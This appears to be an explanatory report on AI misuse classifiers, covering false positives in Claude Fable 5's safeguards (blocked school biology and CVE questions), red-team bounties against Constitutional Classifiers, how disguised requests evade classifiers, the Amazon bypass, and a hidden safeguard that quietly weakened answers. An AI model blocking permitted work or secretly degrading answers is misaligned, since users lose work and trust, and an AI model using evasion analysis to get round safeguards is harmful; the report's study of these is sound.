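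To test how well vocabulary alone would perform, Schwarz trained classifiers only on the frequencies of words or character strings. Their AUROC fell from at least 0.976 on the broad test to between 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, little better than chance. The activation probes scored well above that on the matched pairs, which suggests they had learned something beyond vocabulary, though too little to make usable decisions.

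Three of the five probes met every criterion that Schwarz had set in advance for an "Entanglement Wall", meaning strong results on broad data but poor decisions on matched requests. The other two gave mixed results. An AI model also labelled the requests without seeing Schwarz's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 94 percent of them. However, the model judged that only 72 percent of the pairs had the same form of request. Differences in form should, if anything, make two requests easier to tell apart, so imperfect matching probably doesn't explain the probes' failure.

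Rewriting text can change more than one thing at a time. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the text alone and altering the activations of a guard model, a language model trained to classify requests. The experiment measured how the activations shift as harmful requests become blunter, then added that shift to requests with milder wording. The share flagged rose from 26 to 91 percent, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. A bluntness shift calculated entirely from harmless prompts raised the share to 70 percent at the same strength and 96 percent at double the strength. This guard, the only one tested, therefore responded to bluntness even when the bluntness carried no information about harm.

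### Training on matched pairs

Broad training data may let a classifier rely on vocabulary, so training it on data in which both classes share the same vocabulary might force it to use something else. Schwarz tested this with three of the models. Classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, with an average error of 4 to 11 percent. The same classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets of pairs. The models' activations therefore contain the distinction, which the original probes had failed to learn from broad data.

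It is less clear whether the retrained classifiers respond to intent. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs scored 0.955, and adding activations to the text features did not measurably improve the result. The two sides of the pairs must therefore still have differed in some of their vocabulary. Perhaps the harmless requests used more words like "analyse" and "detect".

Responding to wording isn't necessarily a flaw in a classifier. "Write this malware" and "explain how to detect this malware" use different words because they ask for different things, and any system that reads text has to use the words. Problems arise when a classifier relies on words that merely tend to accompany harmless purposes, such as a mention of a university course, because a malicious user can add them without changing the request.

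Even training data designed to remove surface cues can introduce new ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open guard model whose training data gives each category of harmful request a harmless counterpart with the same topic and, where possible, the same alarming vocabulary. The paper describes intent as the only variable left for the model to use. But each counterpart also names several real statutes, cases or incidents, takes the viewpoint of a defender or scholar, and rules out operational detail. If the training prompts retain those features, the model could learn to recognize a scholarly style instead of a harmless purpose.

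*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined nine guards from six families that check a model's answers, and found that they rely on the wording of refusals as a sign that an answer is safe. Its remedy suppressed much of this reliance without retraining the whole guard, and the guard could still recognize real refusals. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains classifiers to summarize the user's goal before giving a verdict, and reports that this improves classification. However, if a user gives a convincing cover story, the summary would presumably repeat it.

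Better general data also helped, even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted new probes to a reference collection of about 4,000 requests in 43 categories, using methods that account for how activations vary together. At thresholds set without the pairs, these probes caught 87 to 97 percent of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13 to 26 percent of the harmless ones, far fewer than the original probes did. On the other sets, they blocked 5 to 14 percent of the harmless requests but caught as few as 56 percent of the harmful ones.

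### Using a language model as the judge

A more expensive option is to have a language model read the text and decide. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) compared this with fixed patterns for monitoring AI agents that write and run code. One monitor searched each step for 847 text patterns associated with security problems. The other used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each step in context. The pattern monitor raised a false alarm in 77.8 percent of 108 runs in which the agent did nothing wrong, compared with 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also caught more of the harmful runs, 95.4 percent compared with 86.1 percent.

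The patterns caught many harmful runs by accident. In the runs they caught, the first alarm came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because ordinary code had matched a pattern. Felicia and colleagues also tried running the patterns first and sending only uncertain steps to a model, which saves money. False alarms came to 44.4 percent, because the model never reviewed steps that the patterns had misclassified with high confidence.

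Part of the model's advantage may come from the task. A record of an agent's work can show the agent copying a password to an outside server, which is strong evidence of wrongdoing, while a question about a toxin shows only that someone is interested in the toxin.

The comparison closest to screening users' requests is the BELLS benchmark, run in early 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialized filters against six general models that were simply asked to label a prompt harmful or benign. Every general model beat every filter on a score that weighted detection and avoiding false positives equally. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of plain harmless prompts. NeMo, the best filter, which ran on the older general model GPT-3.5, flagged 18.9 percent.

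Several filters responded mainly to the form of a request. LLM Guard caught about 80 percent of harmful requests written as jailbreaks but almost none of those asked plainly. A post on the same benchmark, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that filters flagged questions in jailbreak templates even when they asked how to make hot chocolate. The comparison is a little harsh on LLM Guard and one other filter, which specialize in detecting jailbreaks and related attacks, but the post argues that a filter in real use would face both jailbreaks and plain requests.

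*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to that benchmark, narrowed the finding. It tested 33 systems and found that the best specialized filters had caught up with general models on plain requests. One of them, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9 percent of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. But every request was unambiguously harmful or harmless. The test left out the kind of borderline requests that a pharmacist or a penetration tester is likely to send, so the lack of false positives is little evidence of how often Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag such users.

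The gap remained for harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The median specialized filter flagged 50.4 percent of these and the median general model 14.2 percent. Waibl and colleagues count these flags as errors because the underlying request is harmless, but a company might reasonably want a closer look at someone who hides a harmless question inside a jailbreak. Either way, the specialized filters respond more strongly to the form of a request than the general models do. Newer or larger general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms, not by catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 25.6 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and both caught about 77 percent of the harmful ones.

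A language-model judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four different sets of instructions for spotting commands planted in documents, and its detection rate ranged from 11 to 93 percent. The model reached 93 percent when told to act as a security analyst, but with those instructions it also flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset. Replacing a filter with a language model therefore doesn't by itself solve false positives.

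### Small models, invented requests and no attackers

The strongest evidence that classifiers rely on wording comes from probes on fairly small open models. The largest had 72 billion parameters in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and 32 billion in Schwarz. Some of the probes were trained on only a few hundred prompts, so larger models and more training data might have produced better ones. Results from the five models in the matched-pair study were mixed on whether size helps. The two largest had the highest AUROC on the pairs, but Mistral Small 24B still blocked 68 of the 70 harmless requests, more than the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did.

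Language models also wrote many of the test requests, including all the matched pairs. The requests are single English messages without the earlier conversation and incidental detail that real users supply. Schwarz chose them to be hard to tell apart, whereas even a toxicologist sends many messages that resemble nothing in AdvBench, so the share of harmless requests that the probes blocked is not an estimate of how often real users get blocked.

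The labels in the matched pairs describe what each request asks for, not what the user wants, so a poisoner who typed the harmless version would be labeled harmless. A perfect score on the pairs would therefore show only that a classifier can correctly classify people who are open about their purpose.

None of these tests let an attacker see the classifier's verdict and try again. Some included jailbreaks, but only from fixed collections. Fomin warns that a classifier that performs well on new datasets may still fail against someone trying to evade it.

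The experiments did not test the classifiers that matter most to users. Both versions of BELLS left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because outsiders cannot run them separately from the company's models. Those classifiers are trained on far more than a few hundred prompts, and the newest version does not rely on a probe alone. Developers may also already be training classifiers not to rely on wording. Schwarz describes a detector by He and colleagues whose training data included harmful and harmless requests on related chemistry topics. The experiments show that a classifier can get a near-perfect test score by relying on wording, but not how much any company's own classifier does so.

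## False positives in deployed AI systems

Claude Fable 5 is a useful case of how a company's own classifiers treat harmless users, because Anthropic explained what it meant to block and outsiders measured what the model refused. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted users. Anthropic considered the model's hacking and biology abilities too dangerous to offer to everyone, so Fable 5 came with classifiers that sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

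The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Another safeguard applied to some work on building AI models. Anthropic said the safeguards were stricter than it would like and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that on average they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions.

The restrictions on biology were the broadest. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, the company announced that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change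 would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

The switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, which lets other software call the model directly, a flag led to a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. According to Anthropic, the apps stay on Opus after a switch, and a user who switches back may set off the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation.

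### Four categories of cybersecurity use

Anthropic did not try to block all security work. Anthropic divided it into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
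| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart, studying for certifications | Allow, apart from errors within the safety margin |

Blocks on penetration testers were therefore deliberate. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise two of the prohibited activities for legitimate reasons, evading security software and copying data out of a network. It blocks both because they are common in real attacks and could do great harm.

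Some distinctions between benign and prohibited requests are subtle. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst who repairs a broken sample to watch it run does both, and a classifier has to label the request benign or prohibited based on its text.

Anthropic published the categories after it had suspended and then restored access to Fable 5. The restored model came with a cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had retrained after Amazon reported a bypass. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Both activities belong in the benign category, so the company knowingly accepted more false positives on work it did not want to block.

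### What outsiders measured

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected figures from several organizations whose tests of Fable 5 triggered the classifiers around launch. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model shortly before its release, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35 percent. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100 percent of questions in biology and cybersecurity.

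These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5 percent. That figure is an average over everything people asked the model to do, presumably much of it ordinary coding and writing, while a benchmark's designers choose its mix of subjects. Some of the blocks in these tests were also correct, because cybersecurity benchmarks often ask a model to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic meant to prevent.

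Science questions are a cleaner test. Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, imply that Fable 5 refused at least 37.6 percent of them. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so it leaves out any refused questions that Opus 4.8 got wrong.

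*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, used even easier questions. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for AI models, and required only the letter of the correct answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
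| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, a standard topic in a chemistry course.

The test used only 15 questions per subject, so it is weak evidence for its headline finding that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. If the underlying rates were the same, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would still appear about one time in ten. The evidence for a high block rate in school biology is stronger, because 15 blocks in 15 attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of 78 to 100 percent for the true rate, if the first 15 questions are typical of the rest. The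 test also covered only one point in time, and according to its write-up, Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time.

The zero for computer security most likely differs from the near-total refusals that Vals AI found because the two tests used different kinds of questions. MMLU tests what a student should know about security, and Anthropic counts education as benign, while cybersecurity benchmarks usually contain practical tasks. If that is right, the cybersecurity classifier could already distinguish textbook knowledge from hacking. The biology classifier at launch either couldn't make that distinction or, more likely, had no instructions to make it.

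Security professionals nevertheless reported trouble with routine work. SecurityBrief US quotes one whose team found that terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" frequently triggered the fallback. CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws, which defenders regularly look up. Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign, so at least some of these blocks were probably errors by its own standard. The article does not give the number of blocks.

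The same practitioner contrasted the experience with a "roughly 5% false-positive rate" that they attributed to Anthropic. Anthropic's figure was actually the share of all sessions that were flagged, so even if it is accurate, a team that sends only security prompts should expect a much higher share of its sessions to be flagged.

### How a low average can hide a blocked profession

Suppose biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and the classifiers interrupt 19 of those 20 and 10 of the other 980. Biologists would have 95 percent of their sessions interrupted and everyone else about 1 percent, but the overall rate would be 29 in 1,000, or 2.9 percent, which is below the 5 percent that Anthropic announced.

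In general, if a group accounts for a share s of sessions, and the classifiers interrupt a fraction p of the group's sessions and q of everyone else's, then:

overall rate = s × p + (1 − s) × q

When a group's share of sessions (s) is small, its false positive rate (p) has almost no effect on the overall rate. If biologists accounted for 1 in 1,000 sessions, blocking all of those sessions would add about 0.1 percentage points. If the classifiers flagged nobody else, they could block every session from a group that accounts for nearly 1 in 20, and the overall rate would still be below 5 percent.

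In Vals AI's results, counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score by 38 points and moved the model from second place to 94th on that test. The same change lowered its score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so a customer who looked only at the index would hardly have noticed the classifiers' effect.

The overall rate can also fall without any improvement in the classifier. A toxicologist who is switched to a weaker model every day has little reason to keep asking Fable 5 about toxicology. Once such users leave, or use the model only for tasks like writing grant applications, they stop adding to the number of fallbacks. Some customers seem to have reacted this way. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases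 new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Reporting rates by profession would avoid the problem, but developers often don't know their users' professions. They could instead report rates by subject, as the anonymous test did. Those rates would still group virologists with students studying for a virology exam, but they would be far more informative to both than a single rate for all traffic.

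### The August revision

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Staff first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed content from content to block, with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rewritten rules, retrained the classifier on that data, and checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

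In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. The company expected the biggest change for everyday questions about health and schoolwork, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. It also expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. After the update, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

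The 85 percent is an overall reduction in fallbacks, and different users could have seen very different reductions. Suppose that of 1,000 biology fallbacks under the old classifier, 900 came from students and patients and 100 from laboratory researchers. If the new classifier lets through 850 of the 900 and none of the 100, fallbacks drop by 85 percent, but the researchers still have all 100 of theirs, two-thirds of the 150 that remain. This split is invented, but it fits Anthropic's description of whom the update was for.

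Anthropic's September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, has since described the 85 percent reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither description gives the starting rate of blocked requests. If the classifier had blocked 90 percent of such requests at launch, an 85 percent reduction would leave 13.5 percent blocked, enough for a biology teacher to notice.

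### Did the classifier misfire or follow instructions?

The block on a question about giraffes was deliberate, although it resembles the work of a crude keyword filter. Anthropic had announced on the day of the launch that most biology requests would go to another model, so this explanation was not a response to complaints. Blocking a whole subject still relies on a surface feature, so in biology the safety margin and the reliance on surface features were largely the same thing. Anthropic used the subject as its criterion because it did not yet trust a more precise one.

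The launch classifier probably blocked schoolwork because of the rules and data Anthropic had given it, and not because schoolwork and weapons research look alike. The August revision removed 85 percent of the fallbacks. If the classifier had been unable to distinguish a biology lesson from research on pathogens, this change would also have let through a good deal of the research. The company's check suggests that it did not, although Anthropic published no detection rates with the announcement.

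However, separating school biology from virology still only distinguishes between subjects, so two virologists with opposite aims both get Opus 5. The pharmacist's question about a toxin and a common medicine falls close to the new boundary, since Anthropic now allows more clinical work but still blocks toxicology. Whether the classifier allows or blocks the question, it will probably do the same for a poisoner who asks in the same words.

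The case that the classifier made errors is stronger in cybersecurity. Anthropic had listed debugging and questions about known flaws as harmless, and its classifier still flagged some of them. The company had said in advance that this would happen, which makes it harder to tell an error from a choice. It chose a boundary wide enough that the classifier would sometimes block questions about CVEs, though nobody at Anthropic decided to block any particular question.

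The outside testers mostly asked questions with legitimate answers and counted how many went through. None of them set out to measure how much misuse the classifiers caught, so their results can't show whether the extra blocking at launch stopped anyone dangerous, or whether a narrower classifier would have caught the same people.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, 2026, with a revised cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. It also describes the change as a 60 percent reduction in false positives, but part of the drop comes from a change of policy rather than better accuracy. Anthropic now lets the model search source code for vulnerabilities, including difficult ones that it had previously meant to block.

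Penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled binaries still trigger a fallback. Binaries are the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that source code and binaries are treated differently because defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary.

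This rule makes a surface feature part of the policy itself by using a file's format as a proxy for the purpose of the person examining it. The proxy is sensible, but it has predictable exceptions in both directions. A hospital's security team may want to check a device whose maker won't share the source code, and Anthropic concedes that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons. An attacker interested in open-source software can download the source code, and would then face only the separate block on developing exploits.

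The system card also describes a two-stage classifier modeled on Constitutional Classifiers++. Its probe escalates anything it identifies as related to cybersecurity to a language model, which makes the decision. The first stage therefore selects conversations by subject, but the second can still clear a harmless user.

To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining strictness to a wider safety margin, which it chose because the new model is better at hacking. In a separate test on harmful requests, the classifiers received the highest detection score on the scale.

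Real traffic makes this a better test than exam questions. Its weakness is that a language model sorted the traffic and had to judge purpose from text, just as the classifier does. If the model mistook a penetration tester's harmless session for an attack, the sample would have excluded that session and any error the classifier made on it. The measured false positive rate could therefore be too low for the users whose work looks most like an attack.

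The relative false positive rates for biology and cybersecurity appear to have reversed since the launch. On its current help page, Anthropic lists biology, distillation and AI development as the areas where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. It cites these low rates to justify charging users for requests that those classifiers block before the model produces any output. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage are free. Under Anthropic's narrower definition of a false positive, intentionally blocking a virologist's research presumably doesn't count as one, and the virologist pays for the refused request.

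*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent false positive rate, for a system that reviews conversations afterwards instead of blocking them. Claude assessed the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94 percent of those it labeled high priority. The stronger classifier is also a language model following instructions, so these percentages measure agreement between two automated classifications. If both wrongly flag a toxicologist's conversation, the error is counted as a correct detection.

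A false positive rate of 1 percent would be high for a system that blocks people, because it means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations. That is about twenty times the rate at which Constitutional Classifiers++ marked exchanges for refusal, although a conversation can contain many exchanges. The rate is more tolerable for a system that chooses what to review. Each assessment includes a priority score, so staff can start with the worst cases and skip most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

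All these figures are for Anthropic's models. OpenAI's warning about its own checks suggests that the problem isn't unique to Anthropic, but a warning can't be compared with a measured rate. Developers also count different things. A share of sessions, a share of exchanges and a percentage reduction from an unstated starting point can all describe the same classifier, so these figures can't be used to rank companies.

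Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented Fable 5.2 on November 9. The model keeps strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, states that the system will route many queries in these fields to less capable models. The page gives no false positive rate. Professionals whose work the safeguards disrupt can apply to verification programs for looser ones.

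Fable and Mythos are the same model with different restrictions, so comparing their benchmark scores gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The gap presumably comes mostly from tasks that the classifiers sent to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. This difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the safeguards lowered performance on that test. But the benchmark covers science in general, and a small average loss could again hide a large one for molecular biologists.

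In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the launch safeguards. Anthropic would not have released the model without them, he argued, so the realistic alternative was using Opus all of the time instead of falling back to it 5 percent of the time. That is a fair answer to anyone who felt worse off than before the launch, but a weaker defence of any particular error, because a more precise classifier could have offered the same protection with fewer interruptions.

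The argument also depends on how far the fallback model lags behind Fable, and the gap has grown. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reported 24.7 percent for Fable 5 and 29.0 percent for Opus 5, so a scientist whose requests the August classifier sent to Opus 5 may have lost nothing on work of that kind. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 percent on the same test, and its flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June. Each new version of Fable therefore makes a false positive more harmful to the person flagged, even if the classifier makes no more mistakes.

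## Evasion in adversarial tests and in recorded misuse

Once a classifier blocks requests that contain a certain cue, anyone who wants an answer and knows the cue has a reason to leave it out. Computer scientists call this problem adversarial classification. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer makes the easiest change that gets a message through, and the filter's designer tries to allow for that change in advance.

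In the earlier worked example, 10 in a million exchanges were harmful, and the classifier flagged 95 percent of them and 0.05 percent of the rest. Suppose attackers disguise a share k of the harmful exchanges so well that the classifier flags them no more often than harmless ones. If d is the detection rate for undisguised requests and f is the false positive rate, then:

overall detection rate = (1 − k) × d + k × f

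If attackers disguise half of the harmful exchanges, the detection rate falls from 95 to about 48 percent. The classifier still flags about 500 harmless exchanges, so its precision falls from 1.9 to 0.9 percent. The loss of protection could be larger than the drop in detection, because the people who disguise their exchanges are probably the most serious attackers. If they account for 90 percent of the potential harm, the classifier prevents less than a tenth of the total.

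A perfect disguise is the worst case, and some cues are much harder to drop than others. An attacker can easily replace a blunt verb with a milder one. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon has to receive the instructions in some form, and a classifier that reads the answer can look for them. Let V be the value of an undisguised answer to the attacker, v the fraction of that value that survives the disguise, q the chance that the disguised request gets through, and c the cost of preparing it. A disguise is worthwhile to the attacker if:

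q × v × V > c

A developer can therefore discourage evasion without making it impossible, by lowering q or v or raising c. Red-teaming, in which companies pay people to attack their safeguards, gives rough measurements of all three.

### Paying people to break Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind that Anthropic ran on the first Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons using a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but the estimate relies partly on their own accounts and may be too high.

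None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail and combined each person's reports, the most successful participant had answers to six questions. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since Anthropic described the system to them and told them which answers had met the half-detail standard. But they had less incentive than some real attackers to exceed that standard, because the bounty did not reward it.

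The system's main drawback was that it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it impossible to deploy. The test therefore showed that a very broad block is hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. But it covered only chemical weapons, and no human testers attacked it. A version that applied the improved method to the full range of weapons refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. So in 2025, Anthropic had one system that had withstood human attackers and another that added few refusals for ordinary users, but had not shown both results in a single system.

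The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came closer. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported tests of four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
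|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, retrained | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find and was not universal. Four of the 13 attacks on the previous design were universal, and they took an average of 27 hours each.

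Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. This comparison exaggerates the new design's improvement, because the earlier figure came from different rules and a different sample, and the previous design's rate had already fallen to 0.073 percent after Anthropic retrained it. Still, refusals and serious vulnerabilities both fell, and this is the best available evidence that a developer can reduce false positives and evasion at the same time.

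The vulnerability counts are small, however. At the previous design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the final system on average, but they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If these systems were no better than the old one, a gap that large would appear only about 5 percent of the time. The questions and bounties also changed between tests, so the attempts are not strictly comparable.

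Expert testers outside the bounty program did better and found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Results from paid volunteers are therefore a poor estimate of what the most capable attackers can do.

A lower average refusal rate may not have helped scientists. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had found in 2025 that their classifiers' false positives were more noticeable on chemistry.

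### What a disguise does to the answer

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, using the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model answered 74.2 percent correctly when asked normally, 49 percent with the first disguise and 32.3 percent with the second. The questions have four options, so guessing would get 25 percent. The first disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85 percent. The gap between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

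The 2025 test gives similar evidence. When Sharma and colleagues sent a sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safeguards, it gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent. With the classifiers on, the figure was 0.5 percent. They think the first figure was low because the testers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer useful.

Poor answers hinder someone most when they need many good ones. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step project where an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent.

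But this assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step. With two independent tries, the chance per step rises to 84 percent and the chance of completing all ten to 17 percent. Degraded answers also protect much better against novices than against experts, because an expert can tell which answers are wrong and look up what is missing, while a novice may follow a wrong answer.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

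Researchers at Amazon found a bypass for Fable 5, prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

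The dispute was over how serious the bypass was. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials told the administration that the bypass was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

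Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but its test results are good evidence that this particular output gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All eight of the other models it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

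Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to its strongest models and only got into the safety margin, but its post reports no test of the method on vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot find. The results therefore don't show whether the method could have produced something worse. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

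Anthropic retrained the classifier, which then blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only one known method, and an attacker who learns that it no longer works will look for another. The retraining also caused the extra false positives on programmers' routine coding described earlier, although by Anthropic's own account it denied attackers almost nothing. The source-code searches that Anthropic later allowed on Fable 5.1 closely resemble the task that had caused the problem in June.

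The episode also showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could learn of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would develop the system with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and would let federal authorities test new frontier models before release.

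If the Amazon bypass was as simple as Anthropic's officials said, it would presumably score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools and high on ease of use. A jailbreak's score can also fall without the jailbreak changing, because it is compared with other available tools, which keep improving.

### Why visible safeguards may need to block more

Fable 5 launched with visible safeguards and a hidden one, which could make answers to requests about developing frontier language models less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologized after public criticism and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, while a hidden one can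 be narrower and cause very few false positives.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose each disguised request has a 1 percent chance of getting past a classifier, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

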